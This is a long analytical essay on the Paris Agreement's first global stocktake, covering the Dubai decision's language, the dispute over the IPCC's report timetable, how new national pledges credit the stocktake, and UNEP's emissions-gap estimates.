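The adopted decision, 1/CMA.5, has 196 paragraphs. In most of them the CMA "notes", "recalls" or "welcomes" something, which requires no response. Carbon Brief counted only eight uses of "decides" and eight of "calls on", and ranked "calls on" as the weakest way of inviting governments to act. The decision uses "calls on" for both the energy targets and the transition away from fossil fuels.

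In paragraph 28(a), its most concrete request, the CMA called on Parties to contribute to tripling the world's renewable energy capacity and doubling the average annual rate of energy efficiency improvement by 2030. Neither number came from the synthesis report's executive summary, where the co-facilitators had written only of "scaling up" renewables. The IEA had promoted both before the conference. Outside proposals could therefore enter the decision late if they had enough support, and these two had much more than the phase-out did.

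The targets are less exact than they look because delegates removed some of the details. The draft of 5 December had an option to triple capacity from its 2022 level to 11,000 gigawatts, which implies a starting point of about 3,670. The final decision gives neither the base year nor the total. If capacity had grown by 10% in 2023, a government that used that year as the base would get a target of 12,100 gigawatts. A government that wanted a lower target could choose an earlier year.

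The efficiency target has a similar problem, because two different paths can pass as "doubling by 2030". The same draft put the doubled rate at 4.1% a year, so the 2022 rate was about 2%. If the world improved by 4.1% in each year from 2024 to 2030, energy use per unit of economic output would fall by about 25%. If the rate instead rose evenly and reached 4.1% only in 2030, the fall would be about 20%. Even that would be a large improvement on staying at the 2022 rate, which would give a fall of 13 to 14%.

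In paragraph 37 the CMA used the stronger verb "requests" to ask Parties that had "not yet done so" to revisit and strengthen their 2030 targets by the end of 2024, "as necessary to align" with the temperature goal. Nobody drew up a list of these Parties. At Glasgow in 2021, governments had already urged one another to do the same, and the repetition suggests that the earlier appeal had not achieved enough. The new request was easy to ignore because each government could judge for itself whether its target needed strengthening.

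In paragraph 39, the CMA encouraged all Parties to submit targets for 2035 that cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases and are in line with 1.5 °C. Such targets from most Parties would have removed many of the difficulties in comparing successive pledges. The draft of 5 December had also specified "absolute" reductions, but negotiators removed that word and added a reference to "different national circumstances". In paragraph 38, the CMA repeated Article 4.4, under which only developed countries are expected to set absolute targets. A delegate with long experience of the talks described such combinations to Earth Negotiations Bulletin as "schizophrenic". They are also typical of consensus, where the easiest way to settle a dispute is to include both positions. The evidence on whether governments acted on these paragraphs in their next pledges is mixed.

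### A review that names nobody

None of these requests names a country, in keeping with the 2018 rules, but the rules did allow criticism of groups. In paragraph 17 the CMA noted with concern that developed countries had not cut their emissions to 25–40% below 1990 levels by 2020, as the IPCC had earlier indicated they must. An option in the draft of 5 December went further. It gave the cut that the richer industrialised countries had achieved by 2020, 11.3% excluding land use and forests, and noted that two developed countries, which it did not name, had missed their 2020 targets. The final text omitted the whole passage.

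Governments may have accepted this restriction because decisions required consensus. A country criticised in a draft for expanding its oil production could have blocked the sentence and perhaps the entire decision. A review that criticised individual countries would have needed either a voting rule or an independent author. Since no Party had to defend its own record, governments with positions as different as those of the Marshall Islands and Saudi Arabia could accept the finding that "Parties are not yet collectively on track". The restriction probably also made the technical meetings more open, though there were no equivalent meetings without it for comparison.

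The drawback was that no government had to accept any particular part of the shortfall. In Dubai, opponents of a fossil fuel phase-out accused rich countries of hypocrisy, and a few delegates mentioned British plans to license more drilling in the North Sea. Earth Negotiations Bulletin cites research showing that Australia, Canada and the United States also planned to raise production. The decision omits this kind of information, which a parliament or a journalist could use to put pressure on a minister.

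Even without the restriction, the CMA could not have assigned shares of the shortfall, because there was no agreed formula for doing so. A stocktake could still have listed facts that need no formula, such as which governments had missed their own 2020 targets or had not revised their 2030 pledges, but the Parties chose to leave even those to outside analysts.

### Measured against what scholars had hoped for

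Before the stocktake began, *Catalyzing mitigation ambition under the Paris Agreement* (Hermwille, Siemons, Förster and colleagues, 2019) argued that an ideal stocktake would set the pace for national policymaking, hold governments to account, raise ambition and send a clear signal about the direction ahead. To do this, it would need a public appraisal of the evidence, a format that allowed specific recommendations, high-level political endorsement and suitable timing.

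The stocktake's greatest success was its signal on fossil fuels. Ministers endorsed the outcome, all Parties adopted it, and the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, called it "the beginning of the end" of the fossil fuel era. Kaveh Guilanpour, a former negotiator at C2ES, had wanted a clear signal on fossil fuels, 2025 pledges that reflected it, and a commitment to closer cooperation. He told Carbon Brief that the outcome delivered all of this "to some extent", but that the "moment of truth" would come with the pledges. His caution seems right, because a signal matters only if investors and governments change their plans in response, and nobody could observe that in December 2023.

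The stocktake kept the Paris Agreement's cycle on schedule. The Parties finished it in 2023, even though the pandemic had delayed the UN talks before the process began, and they ran only 23 hours past the scheduled end of the conference. They also reminded each other when their next pledges were due and that they had to explain how the stocktake had informed those pledges. A campaigner at WWF Japan called that reminder "a tiny little confirmation" that would help hold governments accountable.

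The stocktake did poorly on accountability, as one would expect from a review that lacked the country-by-country part Milkoreit and Haapala had found elsewhere. The technical phase, which appraised the evidence, was fairly public and included outside organisations, but the second week in Dubai was not public. Small island states complained that they were not in the room when Al Jaber declared the decision adopted. It counted as consensus under the rules because nobody objected.

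The decision supplied global benchmarks for raising ambition, including a 60% cut in emissions by 2035, but did not translate any of them into national ones. Researchers and developing countries also saw the lack of new money as a serious omission. Lola Vallejo, of the French think tank IDDRI, thought more progress on finance could have produced stronger commitments on emissions, and called it "a pretty big leap of faith" to agree to targets without addressing the investment they require. Governments whose pledges depend on foreign support had a practical reason to be cautious.

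Some governments thought the stocktake had gone too far. In the closing session, Qatar's delegate complained that goals and timelines aimed at sources of emissions conflicted with the bottom-up nature of the Paris Agreement. That conflict is hard to see, because the CMA had asked Parties to contribute "in a nationally determined manner" and "taking into account" their own circumstances. The text better supports the small island states' complaint that promises this loose would not protect them.

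The follow-up was slower than the stocktake itself. UNFCCC's *First global stocktake* (2023), the final draft that the president put to the Parties, provided for a yearly exchange on how the findings were informing new pledges and a separate dialogue, from November 2024 to 2028, on carrying out the stocktake's outcomes. The Parties settled the rules for this dialogue only at the CMA of November 2025, nine months after the deadline for the new pledges. Gender Climate Tracker's *Matters related to the global stocktake* (2025) reproduces the decision, which provides for two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country.

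## Where the stocktake gets its evidence, and the dispute over timing

The delegates in Dubai knew how far off track the world was from governments' reports on their own emissions and policies and from the IPCC's assessment of the science. Ministers launched the second stocktake in Antalya on 18 November 2026. The national reports for it have fixed due dates, but the next IPCC reports still do not, and the stocktake may end before the IPCC publishes its reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions.

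### What governments report about themselves

Article 13 requires biennial transparency reports, in which developed countries must cover the support they give to others as well as their own emissions and progress. The Parties set the end of 2024 as the deadline for the first reports in decision 18/CMA.1, adopted in December 2018. The first stocktake ended in Dubai a year before that deadline, so it had to rely on older kinds of national report, for which developed and developing countries followed different rules. The second stocktake will be the first to draw on reports that nearly all Parties write to a common set of rules.

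Once a Party has filed its report, a team of experts from other countries checks whether it follows the rules, considers how the Party is carrying out its NDC and suggests improvements. The experts may not judge whether the NDC is adequate. Other Parties can then send written questions, which the government answers before taking further questions at a meeting during the UN climate talks. This questioning is officially called "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress" and, as its name suggests, is not very confrontational.

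According to a draft decision by the COP 31 Presidency, 140 Parties had filed a first report by November 2026, experts had carried out 112 reviews, and 80 Parties had entered the questioning stage. Nearly two years after the deadline, more than a quarter of the Parties had not reported, and fewer than half had faced questions. The Parties never adopted the draft (Matiashe, 2026, *COP31 Ends in Deadlock, Leaving Ethiopia To Pick up the Pieces*), but these figures are simple counts of filings.

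Some of the missing reports are allowed, because the least developed countries and small island states may report at their own discretion. Other developing countries can claim flexibility on particular requirements they lack the capacity to meet. They may cover three main gases instead of seven, start their yearly data in 2020 instead of 1990, and supply figures that are three years old instead of two. Each government decides for itself whether it needs these concessions. It has to explain what it lacks and estimate when it will improve, but the reviewers may not challenge its decision. The arrangement brings in countries that would otherwise report nothing, but it leaves more gaps in the global total.

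The second round of reports is due on 31 December 2026, two months before written submissions to the stocktake close. These reports need only cover emissions up to 2024, or up to 2023 for countries that use the flexibility provisions. The third round is due at the end of 2028, a few weeks after the stocktake finishes. The stocktake may therefore have no biennial reports covering 2025, the target year of the completed pledges that Müller expected it to review. Developed countries also file emissions figures every year, so the missing data would mostly be from developing countries, which now produce most of the world's emissions.

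### A scientific panel with its own calendar

National reports show what each country emits, but the stocktake depends mainly on the IPCC for evidence on how much warming will follow and what it would cost to avoid. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member countries and does no research of its own, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) explains. Volunteer scientists assess the published literature in three working group reports, which cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (ways to cut emissions). A synthesis report then summarises all three. Governments settle the schedule and approve the summaries by consensus.

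In Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the dispute, Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, called the IPCC's sixth assessment a "critical element" of the first stocktake. IPCC authors attended the workshops and contradicted governments whose claims went against the evidence. They could show from the mitigation report, for instance, that much of the necessary mitigation was relatively cheap.

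The sixth assessment was ready in time partly by luck, because IPCC cycles last about seven years and stocktakes come every five. Its synthesis report came out in March 2023, nine months before the Dubai decision. If a new synthesis appeared every seven years from 2023, the latest one would be five years old at the 2028 stocktake, three in 2033, one in 2038 and six in 2043.

Governments discussed this mismatch as early as 2017, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for the Third World Network. They considered shortening the cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for each stocktake, but the task group deadlocked. In Dubai the CMA invited the IPCC to consider how best to align its work with later stocktakes. The CMA could not instruct the IPCC, which is a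 separate body, although nearly the same governments sit in both.

In January 2024 the IPCC's members agreed to publish the synthesis report of its seventh assessment in 2029, which is too late for the second stocktake. They have argued since then about when to publish the three working group reports that come before it.

### Four timetables

The technical phase of the second stocktake ends in June 2028, and the CMA is due to adopt its decision that November. A report published by June can inform the discussions among experts, but one published in September would reach only the negotiators, who will already have positions to defend.

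When the IPCC met in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates considered seven timetables and, as Bomzan reports, reduced them to four:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation | Ready by November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
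| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

Under every option, only one of the three reports, on physical science, would be ready before the technical phase ends. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all three between February and April 2028. But India's delegate pointed out that the IPCC chair had conceded in a paper that finishing them before June, as some governments had called for in Sofia in 2024, no longer looked feasible. Two years without a decision had therefore delayed the other two reports past the end of the technical phase, without either side having to win the argument.

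Even the faster options may be too late to be much use. Matti Goldberg, a former member of the UN climate secretariat, told Carbon Brief that the reports would have to be available now or early in the collection of evidence for there to be a meaningful discussion. Otherwise, he expected some Parties to object that it was "too short a timeframe, too big a report".

The timing of the physical science report is hardly in dispute, since all four options put it in April or May 2028. The reports that might slip into 2029 cover the damage climate change does and what governments could do about it. They bear more directly on the money and energy policies that negotiators will argue over at the stocktake.

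### Fresh evidence or enough time

Many developed countries, the Alliance of Small Island States and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028 (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted this. The split is not between rich and poor countries, as was also true of the dispute over the features of NDCs.

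Supporters of 2028 argue that a review should use current evidence. The IPCC's last reports on impacts and mitigation date from February and April 2022 and will be more than six years old when the stocktake ends. Vanuatu's delegates said a delay would deprive countries of scientific information before important meetings, and Dutch delegates said it would "significantly lower the policy relevance" of the assessment. Jim Skea, who chairs the IPCC, also pointed to its rules, under which sessions should be timed to fit with related international meetings as far as possible.

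Governments that prefer 2029 say scientists and officials in developing countries need more time. India's delegation spoke of "profound concerns" about their meaningful participation. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025. On the faster timetables, officials would have to review several long drafts at once while also preparing for the UN climate talks. Patricia Nying'uro, who handles IPCC matters for Kenya, said researchers in developing countries also need time to publish before the cut-off for literature the authors may cite. Saudi Arabia and India also objected on principle that the IPCC's job is broader than supplying the stocktake.

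Supporters of 2028 denied that their schedule was rushed. Saint Kitts and Nevis noted that this cycle includes fewer special reports than the last. Luxembourg argued that the pandemic had delayed the sixth assessment, so the fifth was the proper comparison. Carbon Brief's dates for earlier cycles do not support this argument very well. The fifth assessment took six years from its first meeting to its last working group report. The seventh would take five years and two months under option 1 and exactly six years under option 3. The fourth assessment, which took five years and one month, is a better precedent for the faster schedule, but the literature has grown a great deal since 2007.

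The IPCC's co-chairs defended the overlapping reviews as intentional, saying they let experts see both drafts together. That helps a ministry with ten specialists more than one with a single official.

France publicly accused unnamed governments of trying to slow the schedule arbitrarily. Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia observed that the governments opposed to the 2028 timetable are largely the same ones that have slowed talks elsewhere on cutting emissions. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, said that "clearly, there is obstruction" but also found some of the concerns about inclusion legitimate. Her reading is probably the best one. If limited capacity were the only reason for seeking a delay, one would expect the least developed countries to lead the campaign for it, but they oppose it. Still, Kenya's point about publication is specific and hard to dismiss,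 and it would hold even if Saudi Arabia had other motives for agreeing with it.

### Six failures and a partial budget

In the six earlier cycles, governments agreed on a timetable within seven months to just under two years. The seventh cycle began in July 2023, and its members have failed to agree on one in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa. The Hangzhou session overran by more than 30 hours, and many delegates from small island states and least developed countries had to leave before the final decisions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*. In Lima the co-chairs offered a compromise that gave reviewers more time and moved the last two reports to July and September 2028. The members did not agree to this, but approved a stopgap so that work could continue in 2026. In Bangkok they also failed to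 agree on a process for settling the timetable.

The authors kept writing throughout the dispute. Skea acknowledged, in Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*, that not knowing when the reports are due makes the work harder for people who volunteer hundreds of hours. But the members could agree on activities one year at a time, as long as every proposed timetable included the same meetings.

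The timetables diverge from 2027. A budget for that year has to pay for particular author meetings and review periods, so it favours one timetable over another, and some governments opposed budget proposals for that reason. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session in Addis Ababa reports that Skea suspended the talks with neither a timetable nor a budget and called the outcome a "profound disappointment". The group charged with finding a compromise had started work only on the second of five days.

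The members resumed their session online on 1 December and agreed a partial budget for 2027 early on 4 December. Skea called it a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed session. Without this budget, the secretariat could not have spent money it already had, so author meetings would have stopped. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the IPCC's upbeat press release "optimistic" and even "misleading", because work would continue under very difficult conditions.

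The online format also gave some support to the argument about unequal capacity. More than 30 African countries had warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten managed to take part.

The members again postponed the decision on the timetable, this time to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. As chair, he had a reason to set an early deadline, to press governments to decide, and the drafts are well advanced, so 2028 may still be possible. But each postponement helps the governments that want 2029, whatever their reasons.

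### A date for the review but none for the evidence

The stocktake takes place even if the Parties to the Paris Agreement cannot agree, but the IPCC's reports have no timetable unless its members agree on one. Governments that want later reports may therefore be able to keep two of the stocktake's main sources out of it by withholding their consent, without disputing any of the findings. A fixed review date is of little use when members can delay the evidence in this way.

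It is uncertain how much the stocktake would lose. Article 14 does not name the IPCC, so governments could use the UN Environment Programme's yearly reports on the emissions gap, data from the International Energy Agency, or the IPCC's own special report on cities, due in 2027. Hare worries that relying on other sources would also let in "so-called science", since none has the same standing with governments. Goldberg and de Pryck both doubt that better-timed reports would change what governments want. The Dubai talks support their view, because negotiators there had the complete sixth assessment and still weakened the language on fossil fuels. New reports would mainly make weak language harder to defend.

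The simplest protection would be a default timetable for the evidence, like the one Article 14 provides for the stocktake. Reports would be due on set dates unless the members agreed to change the dates, and a budget covering the whole cycle would remove the yearly opportunity to block the reports. This matters more for a scientific panel on AI, because several generations of models could come and go during a three-year delay.

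The authors could instead set their own dates and publish without government approval, as the first stocktake's co-facilitators did. But governments can decline to build on a report they have not endorsed, as many did in Dubai. Governments find IPCC summaries harder to disown because they have approved every line, but they can also delay the timetable by withholding that approval.

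## Whether pledges rose after the first stocktake

The pledges due in 2025 were the first that governments wrote after a completed stocktake. Most governments filed them late. Nearly all the new pledges that researchers have examined mention the stocktake, but the pledges hardly changed how much warming analysts expect.

### Thirteen on time, 167 in the end

From the thirteen Parties that met the February 2025 deadline, the number grew as follows:

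| Date | Parties with a new NDC | Share of all Parties |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | 13 | 7% |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 | 33% |
| Early March 2026 | 134 | 69% |
| 10 July 2026 | 149 | 77% |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 | 86% |

The September and March figures come from *GST in NDCs* (Beuermann, Brandemann and colleagues, 2026), and the last two come from the compliance committee and the COP 31 Presidency.

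Seventy Parties filed between October 2025 and early March 2026, a period that included the November climate conference in Belém. The EU and its 27 member states account for 28 of them, because they share a single NDC. Governments apparently treated the conference as the real deadline, since ministers who arrived without a pledge would have had to explain why. As a result, the UN climate secretariat could add up only a third of the pledges in September 2025. Of the thirty largest emitters, India, Iran, Vietnam, Egypt and Argentina had still not filed by the end of January 2026.

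A late pledge is not necessarily a weak one, since a government may argue for a year about a costly target when it could have agreed on a modest one quickly. But filing late leaves less time to act. A Party that files its 2035 target in November 2026 has about nine years to meet it, instead of nearly eleven if it had filed on time. When ministers launched the second stocktake that month, 27 Parties had still not submitted the pledge that was supposed to respond to the first.

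### Credit for the stocktake

The rules require governments to explain how the stocktake influenced their NDCs. Beuermann and colleagues at the Wuppertal Institute in Germany studied how far governments had done so, in work for the German Environment Agency. Their sample consisted of 75 NDCs filed by 31 January 2026, which cover 102 Parties and 81.25% of global emissions. It includes the American NDC, although the United States left the agreement that month. They favoured large emitters and NDCs with targets for 2035 or later, and added smaller countries for geographical balance. Parties that had filed nothing could not be in the sample, so the results describe the more diligent governments.

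The researchers picked fourteen passages from the Dubai decision on cutting emissions. For each one, they counted an NDC as crediting the stocktake if it discussed the same topic in a passage about the stocktake. If an NDC described solar farms at length but never connected them with the stocktake, they counted it only as covering the topic. Where an NDC credited the stocktake, they also recorded whether it offered a general statement, a policy, or a target with a number and a date.

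The researchers used Google's NotebookLM, an AI tool, to extract the relevant passages and translate them where necessary, then checked its output against the original documents in three rounds of review. Reviewers can spot a wrong quotation more easily than a missed passage, so the counts are perhaps more likely to be too low than too high.

Of the 75 NDCs, 69 (92%) mention the stocktake. The UN climate secretariat found a similar share, 88%, among the 64 Parties that filed by September 2025. Fifty-three of the 75 NDCs (71%) refer to at least one of the fourteen passages, and Switzerland and the UK refer to twelve each. Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Sierra Leone, Venezuela and Zimbabwe do not mention the stocktake.

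Counting documents overstates the uptake, because China, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Mexico refer to none of the fourteen passages. Together they produce about 35% of global emissions, more than two fifths of the emissions covered by the whole sample.

The results also differ a great deal by topic:

| Topic in the Dubai decision | NDCs that credit the stocktake | NDCs that cover the topic but never credit the stocktake for it | NDCs that credit it and set a target |
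|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables and energy efficiency | 45 (60%) | 30 | 28 |
| Transition away from fossil fuels | 32 (43%) | 17 | 8 |
| Forests and ecosystems | 31 (41%) | 42 | 20 |
| Targets for the whole economy | 31 (41%) | 35 | not recorded |
| Methane and other gases | 30 (40%) | 37 | 15 |
| Road transport | 26 (35%) | 41 | 12 |
| Coal power | 20 (27%) | 14 | 7 |
| Fossil fuel subsidies | 14 (19%) | 10 | 2 |
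| Revisiting 2030 targets | 7 (9%) | 10 | not recorded |

The 9% is the most discouraging figure for anyone who hoped that a stocktake would make governments raise their pledges, because it concerns the paragraph that asked them to strengthen targets already in force. They could answer most of the other paragraphs with plans for the next decade. The figure somewhat understates the response, since Beuermann and colleagues compared the old NDCs with the new ones and found that some governments had strengthened their 2030 targets without mentioning it. The request also asked for revisions by the end of 2024, so officials drafting a 2035 target in late 2025 may have considered it out of date.

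### Why the numerical goals did better

Beuermann and colleagues conclude that governments take up numerical goals more readily than general appeals, and they recommend that the second stocktake set more numerical goals. This is plausible because an official can compare a global goal, such as tripling renewable capacity by 2030, with the national plan, and a journalist can later ask about the difference. An appeal to speed up low-emission technologies gives them no figure to compare. Thirty NDCs credit the stocktake on that topic, but only three set a target.

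Numbers cannot be the whole explanation, though. The paragraph on fossil fuels came second in the count, yet its only figure is the 2050 date for net zero emissions. Half of the NDCs that credit the stocktake on methane include a target, although the Dubai decision gives no figure for methane. The paragraph on renewables had other advantages. Renewables have become cheap, many governments wanted to build them anyway, and the researchers counted an NDC if it mentioned either renewable energy or energy efficiency. The coal paragraph is much narrower and has little relevance for countries that burn no coal.

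Including a number in a goal may affect whether governments set a target more than whether they mention the goal. Of the NDCs that credit the stocktake on renewables and efficiency, 62% set a target, compared with 25% of those that credit it on fossil fuels.

### Credit is not cause

A government can credit the stocktake with a decision it had already taken. The EU's NDC is one of the study's examples of a renewables target, with a goal for renewables to supply at least 42.5% of final energy use by 2030. The EU had adopted that goal in October 2023, two months before the Dubai decision. Governments are also required to explain how the stocktake influenced their pledges, which encourages them to credit it. The 92% therefore measures, at least in part, how many governments met this requirement.

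The opposite error is also possible, since a government may have changed its plans because of the stocktake without crediting it. For instance, 35 NDCs discuss economy-wide targets without connecting them to the stocktake. The researchers suspect that most of these governments were moving in that direction anyway, but the documents are not enough to confirm this. The think tank E3G, whose tracker they cite, found numerical renewables targets in 64 of 101 new NDCs, whether or not they credited the stocktake. Many governments evidently set such targets without citing the Dubai outcome.

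Beuermann and colleagues leave for further research whether the stocktake changed what governments were willing to do or only gave existing plans "a new vocabulary". Their study doesn't systematically compare the new NDCs with the previous round, and it has no comparison group of governments that went without a stocktake. Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing how pledges changed on topics that the Dubai decision covered and on topics that it ignored, or by interviewing the officials who drafted the pledges.

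The researchers propose using the 2027 review of the information that must accompany an NDC to require each Party to justify leaving out a stocktake finding that is clearly relevant to it. A country that generates most of its electricity from coal, for example, would have to explain why it left out the paragraph on coal. This would make omissions easier to see, but governments already ignore some existing requirements. Twelve of the 75 NDCs contained none of the mandatory information, and China, Brazil and Indonesia left out the subsection on the stocktake.

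### Cuts promised and cuts required

A pledge can rise without any reference to the stocktake, and one full of references can stay where it was. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) therefore ignores what governments write about their motives and adds up the cuts they promise. Its Emissions Gap Report for 2026 came out in October. According to the executive summary, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces, global emissions would have to change as follows from their 2025 level:

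| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut if Parties fully carry out their new NDCs | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Cut on a path that keeps warming below 2 °C | 11% | 24% |
| Cut on the path with the lowest overshoot of 1.5 °C | 18% | 45% |

Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that UNEP now considers an overshoot, a period in which warming exceeds 1.5 °C before falling back, "imminent and unavoidable". On the path with the lowest overshoot, warming has a 66% chance of peaking no higher than 1.7–1.8 °C and around a 50% chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. The return would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air over the century, and UNEP is unsure whether that much can be removed.

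The new pledges would deliver between a quarter and a third of the cut required by 2035 on the lowest-overshoot path, and roughly half of the cut required on the 2 °C path. These fractions are based on central estimates, and the models vary widely. Paths below 2 °C involve cuts of 9% to 51% by 2035, and the pledges fall near the bottom of that range. They fall well below the range for the lowest overshoot, which starts at 30%.

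UNEP puts the gap in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for the lowest-overshoot path and 6 billion for the 2 °C path, even if governments also carry out the pledges that depend on foreign support. The 16 billion figure is lower than in earlier editions mostly because the benchmark changed. The gap would be 25 billion tonnes against the previous 1.5 °C path, which assumed that deep cuts had begun in 2020. Governments did not make those cuts, so the modellers now start from 2025 and accept a higher peak.

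The new benchmark is reasonable, since past emissions can't be cut. But a review that regularly moves its benchmark to whatever is still possible will understate how far governments have fallen behind. The required pace of cuts shows the delay better. It rose from 5.0% a year between 2019 and 2030 under the old benchmark to 5.7% a year between 2025 and 2035 under the new one, even though the new benchmark accepts a worse result.

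### Progression at the same pace

UNEP's figures also show how every government could comply with the progression rule while the pledges as a whole stayed about as weak as before. A Party can announce a bigger cut simply by extending its old trend by five years. Taking the middle of each range, emissions would be 6.5% below their 2025 level in 2030 and 13% below it in 2035. The 2035 pledges are stronger in that emissions would be lower, but emissions would fall at practically the same speed, by 1.3% a year in the first five years and 1.4% a year in the next five.

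Climate Action Tracker's *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to irrecoverable overshoot* (2026) supports this conclusion in a different way. Its analysts expect 2.6 °C of warming if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as they projected before the 2035 round. They consider that round closed and conclude that it brought no meaningful improvement. They project 2.7 °C under current policies, so meeting all of these targets would lower warming by only 0.1 °C.

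The tracker's projection that also includes binding long-term targets did improve, from 2.2 °C to 2.1 °C of warming. The projection based on 2030 and 2035 targets alone did not change, so the improvement presumably comes from promises for later decades, which future governments will have to keep.

UNEP's estimates are close to these. It expects 2.8 °C under current policies and 2.6 °C under current commitments, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). A year earlier, its figure for fully implemented pledges was 2.3–2.5 °C, down from 2.6–2.8 °C the year before that. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1 °C of that fall to changes in method, and says the coming American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1 °C. That leaves about 0.1 °C for the first NDCs of the new round. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, said the pledges "barely move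 the needle", according to Tandon and Keating's *UNEP* (2025).

A third estimate is much lower, mostly because it uses an earlier starting year. The UN climate secretariat calculated in October 2026 that the pledges would cut emissions by 6% from 2019 levels by 2035, a tenth of the roughly 60% needed to limit warming to 1.5 °C, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. Emissions have grown since 2019. If they grew by 0.8% a year, the average for the past decade, UNEP's cut of 11–15% from 2025 levels is equivalent to about 7–11% from 2019 levels.

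We also cannot learn much about a pledge from a country's success in meeting it. The climate scientist Rogelj (2026) pointed out that the countries on course to meet their NDCs have typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce. Such a government can report full compliance every two years even if its NDC has no effect on what it does.

### How much of the earlier fall belongs to Paris

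Defenders of the agreement measure progress from before the first stocktake. C2ES notes that projected warming for 2100 has fallen from 3.7–4.8 °C to 2.6–2.8 °C since the Parties adopted the agreement, and argues that climate impacts would be worse without it. The COP 31 Presidency drafted a sentence for the Antalya conference declaring that the agreement "is working", citing a fall in projected warming from more than 4 °C to around 2.6 °C. UNEP also believes that the agreement played a key role in lowering projections and encouraging renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025).

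The size of the fall in projected warming depends heavily on the starting figure. *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, a Tạp chí Môi trường article on UNEP's 2025 report, puts the warming expected when the agreement was adopted at 3–3.5 °C. From there to C2ES's current figure, the fall is about half a degree, measured between midpoints. From C2ES's own starting point, it is about a degree and a half. The higher starting figures match the IPCC's 2014 estimate for a world that adopts no further climate policies, a baseline that makes the treaty look more effective. The draft for Antalya makes the fall look larger still, because its 2.6 °C assumes that governments will carry out their plans in full.

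Whatever its size, the fall has at least three possible causes: the agreement, cheaper technology and domestic politics. C2ES and UNEP credit the agreement without isolating its effect. Isolating it would be hard because nearly every country joined, which leaves no comparable group of outsiders. A comparison of emissions before and after 2015 would also include the effects of the pandemic and of changes of government in dozens of countries.

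Emissions have grown more slowly since 2015, but the figures don't measure the treaty's share of the slowdown. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, and by 0.8% a year after that. If they had kept growing at the old rate, emissions in 2025 would have been about 9% higher, a difference of more than 5 billion tonnes. This substantial difference is the combined result of everything that happened in those ten years.

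Technology probably deserves some of the credit. UNEP observes that solar and wind power have continuously grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015. If the agreement had been the main driver, we would expect countries to build renewables roughly in line with their pledges, and India does not fit this pattern well. Climate Action Tracker reports that India and China are installing renewables at a record pace, yet in early March 2026 India was more than a year late with its new NDC. India was evidently building solar and wind power for its own reasons.

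Domestic politics explains much of the variation between countries. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by a total of 7.2 billion. Nearly all of them belonged to the same treaty, so membership cannot explain the difference. Climate Action Tracker's analysts accuse the United States, Canada and New Zealand of rolling back climate policy on a large scale. The United States left the agreement, but Canada and New Zealand remained members in good standing.

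The defenders' best reply is that these causes also affect one another. Solar panels became cheap partly because governments subsidised them, and companies may build more factories if a treaty leads governments to expect climate policy elsewhere. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies do reduce emissions. A minister who wants such a policy can use an international deadline against reluctant colleagues, and a goal such as net zero by 2050, which C2ES thinks the agreement has made normal, may influence investment for decades. A statistician would probably attribute these effects to technology or domestic politics, because they would appear in prices and national laws.

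Critics point to the timing. By the co-facilitators' own figures, the largest fall in projected warming came between the 2010 forecast and the first pledges in 2015, before any review under the agreement. Climate Action Tracker judges that global climate action has stalled for five years in a row, a period that includes the whole first stocktake and the round of pledges that followed.

The timing argument narrows what defenders of the cycle can claim, but it does not refute them, because progress might have gone backwards without the cycle, especially after the American withdrawal. The most plausible achievement of the Paris Agreement is that almost every government wrote down a climate plan, many of them for the first time. There is much less evidence that governments then review the total, see that it is too small and promise more, which is the step that distinguishes a ratchet cycle from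 a single round of pledges.

### No agreed response in Antalya

Governments could respond jointly to the shortfall at the conference in Antalya in November 2026. The COP 31 Presidency prepared a cover decision, a general text that conferences use for their main political messages. A draft of 19 November expressed "deep concern" that warming would exceed 1.5 °C and urged Parties to "strive to overachieve" their targets. Such a request implies that the pledges are too low, but it does not change them.

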